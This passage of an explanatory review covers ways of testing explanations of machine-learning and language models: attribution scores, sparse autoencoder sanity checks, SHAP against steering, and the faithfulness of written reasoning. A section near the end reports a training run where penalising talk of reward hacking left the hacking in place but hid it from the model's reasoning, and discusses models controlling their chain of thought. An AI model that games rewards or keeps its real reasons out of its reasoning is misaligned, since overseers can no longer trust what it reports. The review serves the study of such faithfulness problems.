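$$p \ge \frac{2\varepsilon}{LR},$$

unless the affected interval is cut off by the edge of the range, which can halve the bound. With $R = 1$, $L = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 5% and the tester needs 59 queries. At the edge it is 2.5%, which takes 119.

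Without a limit on the slope, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between two tested values. Direct querying therefore has the same difficulty as explanations when a user wants to draw conclusions about untested inputs, but it gives exact answers for the inputs tested. Those inputs must also be realistic, so a lender whose model uses both income and tax paid should raise the two together.

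Applicants generally can't query a bank's model, so the bank has to run the queries for them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation stating where it holds. The paper's example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, a rejected applicant should increase their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for larger amounts as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job may alter the decision. The researchers could derive these limits exactly because a decision tree divides the inputs into boxes. Doing the same for a large neural network would be much harder.

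Another response is to train the attributions for the specific question being asked. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn a ranking of a language model's internal components by repeatedly replacing the lower-ranked ones with their values from another input and checking whether the model keeps its original behaviour. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply, since their scores need not be complete or linear and the training directly optimises the user's chosen objective. They are right about the conditions, but that doesn't make the ranking accurate. It still has to predict the effect of replacing components on new inputs, and success at that would not show how the model responds to a different kind of change.

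## Testing explanations of language models

A language model reads a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. People explain its output by marking words in the prompt, by naming features inside the network, or by asking the model to write its reasons. Testers check these explanations as they check saliency maps, by altering something and measuring how the output changes.

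### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose an explanation picks out a set of words $r$ from a text $x$, and $f$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Two scores measure whether those words mattered:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near or below zero. The two scores are deletion and insertion tests on one chosen set of words instead of a full ranking.

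Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.30 without "wonderful" and 0.95 for "wonderful" alone, that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of −0.05. A word that does well on sufficiency can still do badly on comprehensiveness if another word in the text leads the model to the same prediction.

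Deletion works poorly when the model writes text. A prompt with missing words is often ungrammatical and so off-distribution. Each token of the answer also depends on the tokens the model has already written. If the answer opens with a verdict, deleting a word from the prompt may hardly affect the rest, even if that word decided the verdict. The model also outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, rather than a single score.

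Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine and correct. It scales each word's attribution $s_i$ to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the word with probability $s_i$. Otherwise it replaces the vector that represents the word with zeros. The tester then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after, $p$ and $p'$, using the Hellinger distance:

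$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[\sum_{v}\big(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

This is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. With $\Delta_0$ for the distance when every word is zero, the soft scores are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\Delta_{\text{keep}}}{\Delta_0}\Big), \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0},$$

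where $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ comes from removing each word with probability $s_i$ instead of keeping it. Higher is better for both.

### Controlling how much each method leaves in place

The flaw is that a method with larger attributions keeps more words. Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
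|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random attributions | 80 | 0.132 |

(Value zeroing sets a word's internal representation to zero and records the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.)

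Random attributions came second, and the scores follow the number of words kept almost perfectly.

The correction raises every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words the attributions 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words identically, but the original test keeps 1 word on average for the first method and 1.8 for the second. With a target of 0.45, $\alpha$ is ½ for the smaller attributions and 1 for the larger ones, which makes the two sets equal. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

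They applied the corrected scores to the language models Llama and Mistral on five datasets. Random attributions now had the worst average sufficiency for both models, as they should. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. On SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, random attributions beat seven of the eight methods for one model and all eight for the other.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but neither lead is convincing. For one model, Grad-ELLM scored 0.520 and DeepLIFT scored 0.517. For the other, the average depends heavily on BoolQ, where most scores were around 2, while scores on the other datasets were all below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall from first to fourth.

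Most methods beat random attributions only when the target was above 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the wrong words at the top. The correction also can never keep more than half the words when a map gives half of them exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A prompt with zeroed vectors is still unlike normal text, as Hase and colleagues' comparison had suggested.

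### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Words in the prompt are only the input to a language model's computation. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$. Single numbers in this list can be hard to interpret because one of them may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that re-expresses $h$ as a much longer list of features, $z$, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs $h$ from them:

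$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in which one feature pushes the model's activity.

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. A name such as "expressions of kindness" describes when the feature is active but not how it affects the output. To test that effect, researchers can steer the model by adding an amount $a$ to feature $j$, which adds $a$ times column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the model's activity, and observing how the output changes. Ablation sets the feature to zero and is the equivalent of deleting a word.

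Sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can be as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. Neurons are therefore a natural control in any test of sparse autoencoder features.

### Can SHAP predict the effect of a feature?

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the results of steering. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on the autoencoder's features to tell positive from negative film reviews. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then explained both probes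 using SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input.

They measured each feature's real effect by steering it at the last token and recording the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for the 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and these effects.

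| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and the two gradient methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP values were weakly but significantly related to the size of a feature's effect, but not to its direction. The probe's weights predicted the direction best.

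The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the attributions can explain much of this pattern. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, all three methods give feature $j$ the average attribution

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average over 2,000 test reviews and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 reference reviews. Both sets of reviews come from the same randomly divided collection, so the two averages differ only by chance, typically by about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is then almost a coin toss. Its size still tends to be larger for features with large weights and a wide range, which could account for the correlation of 0.256.

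Attributions for single sentences don't have this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's SHAP values had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of each feature's effect under ablation, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values. The correlation is still weak, perhaps partly because the attributions explain the probe while the effects come from GPT-2. Even a perfect account of the probe could fail to predict the effects if GPT-2 uses the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because users want to know about the language model.

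The three methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. For the neural-network probe, the correlations between methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The results in the table are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

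They also made 100 pairs of sentences by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and another 100 by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether the attributions identified the features whose activity had changed. SHAP's AUC was 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions, close to guessing. LIME similarly did poorly with missing watermarks.

For additions, the averaged SHAP values, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792. This suggests that added sentiment usually changes the same group of features, and that SHAP's attributions for the particular sentence did not make those features easier to find.

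### Names for features in a random network

The weight randomisation test of 2018 also applies to sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They describe the experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

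A third language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. To score the description, the tester marked tokens in new passages and asked the language model which markings were right for that feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap was larger for small models, consistent with an earlier result for one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

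A random network can have describable features because its input already has structure. Suppose a token's vector is a combination of a few underlying features, $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies it by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a combination of the same few features in new directions. A sparse autoencoder can find them again, and one of them may be active only on the word "dog". The description "active on the word dog" is then correct, although the network has learned nothing about dogs.

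Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. They found that a simple measure of variety did separate the two kinds of network. If $q_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$-\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t.$$

A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so the features remained tied to one or a few tokens. But the noise control also had high entropy, so a high value means little unless the feature also has a good description.

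*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same criticism to the whole field. Its title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and used standard statistics to find brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper notes that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

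### Random features in a trained network

A tester can also keep the language model as trained and randomise parts of the sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They fixed the feature directions at random values, fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual.

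They report that these baselines scored close to ordinary sparse autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test swaps feature values between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the city's country but keeps other facts the same.

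The partly fixed version is a much weaker control than the word "random" suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so a direction could become

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training prefers. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction therefore leaves a great deal of room for learning.

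The strictly fixed versions did worse on most measures. They reconstructed 58% to 60% of the variation in the model's activity, against 85% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 79% for the partly fixed one. On editing facts, they scored between 0.57 and 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74. But the version with completely fixed directions scored 0.70 on the concept test, the same as the ordinary version. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, so this test in particular needs a random control.

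Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed 71% of the variation. The fourth type recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

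Two later studies support that distinction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they measured what share of the other 95 contained a matching feature, meaning one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most features had a match in either nearly all of the others or almost none.

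Removing features that nearly always recurred across seeds damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many features that almost never recurred. The comparison used more of the rarely recurring features because they were also active less often. In a GPT-2 with random weights, features again received good descriptions but did not recur from one seed to the next. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal a fault that description scores miss. It doesn't show that a feature's name is correct, since two runs can produce the same feature with the same wrong name.

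*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used a stricter test of feature names on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second language model was given only a feature's name and had to pick out the passages that activated the feature. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed. When Shen fitted the same kind of probe to ordinary neurons or to a random set of directions, the share of features that could be named fell by roughly half. This comparison is better evidence for sparse autoencoders than a high average score, because the random control did clearly worse.

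### Testing the reasons a model writes

A language model can also generate explanations of its answers in words. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and others add a rationale afterwards. Either text may be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the answer.

If a rationale cites passages, a tester can delete them and measure how much the prediction changes. Shen asked language models to predict outcomes of a clinical trial from its plan, such as whether it would be completed. Shen then deleted the passages cited in an explanation and divided the resulting change in the prediction by the change from deleting the same number of random passages. A ratio of 1 means the cited passages affected the prediction no more than random ones. The language models' rationales did worse on these deletion tests than explanations from a probe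 on the features of a sparse autoencoder. The probe had an advantage because its prediction is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts.

Rationales often cite facts or arguments instead of passages. In that case, the tester can ask a question, record the answer, and ask it again with one fact changed or with a hint added, such as a note that an expert favours option B. The tester then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the changed fact or the hint.

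| | Reasoning cites the change | Reasoning doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Consistent with a faithful account | A cause is missing from the account |
| Answer stays the same | The cited item made no difference here | Consistent with a faithful account |

The lower left case isn't always a fault, because another reason may be enough to produce the same answer, as when a deletion test removes only one of two duplicate features.

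Some answers also switch by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers switch to option B after the hint, and 30 switch to B when the tester asks again without it. The hint then caused about 270 of the switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 90 of the 300 cases, it does so in at most about a third of the 270 cases where the hint had an effect.

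Shen's main experiment shows how large the effect of added information can be. The language model deepseek-v4-flash predicted outcomes from trial plans alone, then with a list of concepts found in each plan. Each line of the list gave a concept and the outcome it had been associated with in past trials. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which 50 is chance, and the change when Shen reversed the association in every line.

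| Prediction | Without the list | Change with the correct list | Change with the reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion | 61.0 | +10.1 | −18.2 |
| Serious adverse events | 66.4 | +11.0 | −11.8 |
| Duration | 66.0 | +9.6 | −27.5 |
| Sample size | 57.2 | +10.4 | −9.9 |
| Patient dropout | 52.8 | +12.0 | −3.4 |

All the changes except the last are statistically significant. In a further control for trial completion, Shen told the model to revise its answer but gave it no list. Accuracy hardly changed (+0.3), so the content of the list was responsible for the earlier changes. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, was less easily misled, with an accuracy of 63.7 after revising its answers using a reversed list, against 62.9 without any list.

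If a reversed line led the model to the wrong answer, its rationale should cite that line. In this task the model had instructions to use the list, so citing it would be natural. A model is more likely to omit a reason from its rationale when training discourages it from writing that reason down.

### When training penalises the stated reason

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended), and the penalty also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

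If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a small improvement.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single pair of runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

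Some models may also be able to control what they write without such training. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control their chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. If a model scores high, the absence of a reason from its chain of thought is weaker evidence that the reason played no part in its decision, though the score doesn't show that the model hides its reasons.

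### Agreement and validity

Many of the tests above have the same weakness as deletion tests on images, namely that the changed input or activity may be unlike anything in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include this problem in their definition of faithfulness. (Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on randomisation tests, is one of them.) They call an attribution faithful for a given model, a given set of interventions and a given tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions:

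- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's score for a token and $\Delta\hat\ell$ is the change implied by the attribution, then $|\Delta\ell - \Delta\hat\ell| \le \xi$.
- *Validity*: the model's training prepared it for the interventions, for example by including texts with masked words.

By this definition, SHAP values computed with an arbitrary blank token fail on validity, even if they perfectly predict the effect of inserting the blank. A chain of thought fails on agreement if changing its stated reasons doesn't change the answer. A probe can fail on agreement because it may detect information that the language model contains but never uses.

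Madsen and colleagues trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. It learned by filling in masked words, so replacing a word with the mask is a valid intervention. Just before the output, its activity is a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder, so the effect of removing one contribution is known exactly. On benchmarks, it scored on average within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

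An explanation can correctly predict a concept's effect when the concept's label is wrong. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender, so the label would mislead readers even if the attribution correctly predicted every effect of changing the concept. Madsen and colleagues therefore separately require that the labels describe the concepts accurately and that the labelled concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction.

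The choice of interventions is just as important. Suppose a medical note gives a patient's age twice, and a model uses only the first mention when both are present. Training with masks may teach it to use the second when the first is missing. Masking either one then has no effect, so both get an attribution of zero. These attributions are perfectly faithful if the test masks only one word at a time. If it can also mask both mentions together, the attributions predict no change, but the model's recommendation may change completely. Neither version of the test would show that the model had used the first mention.
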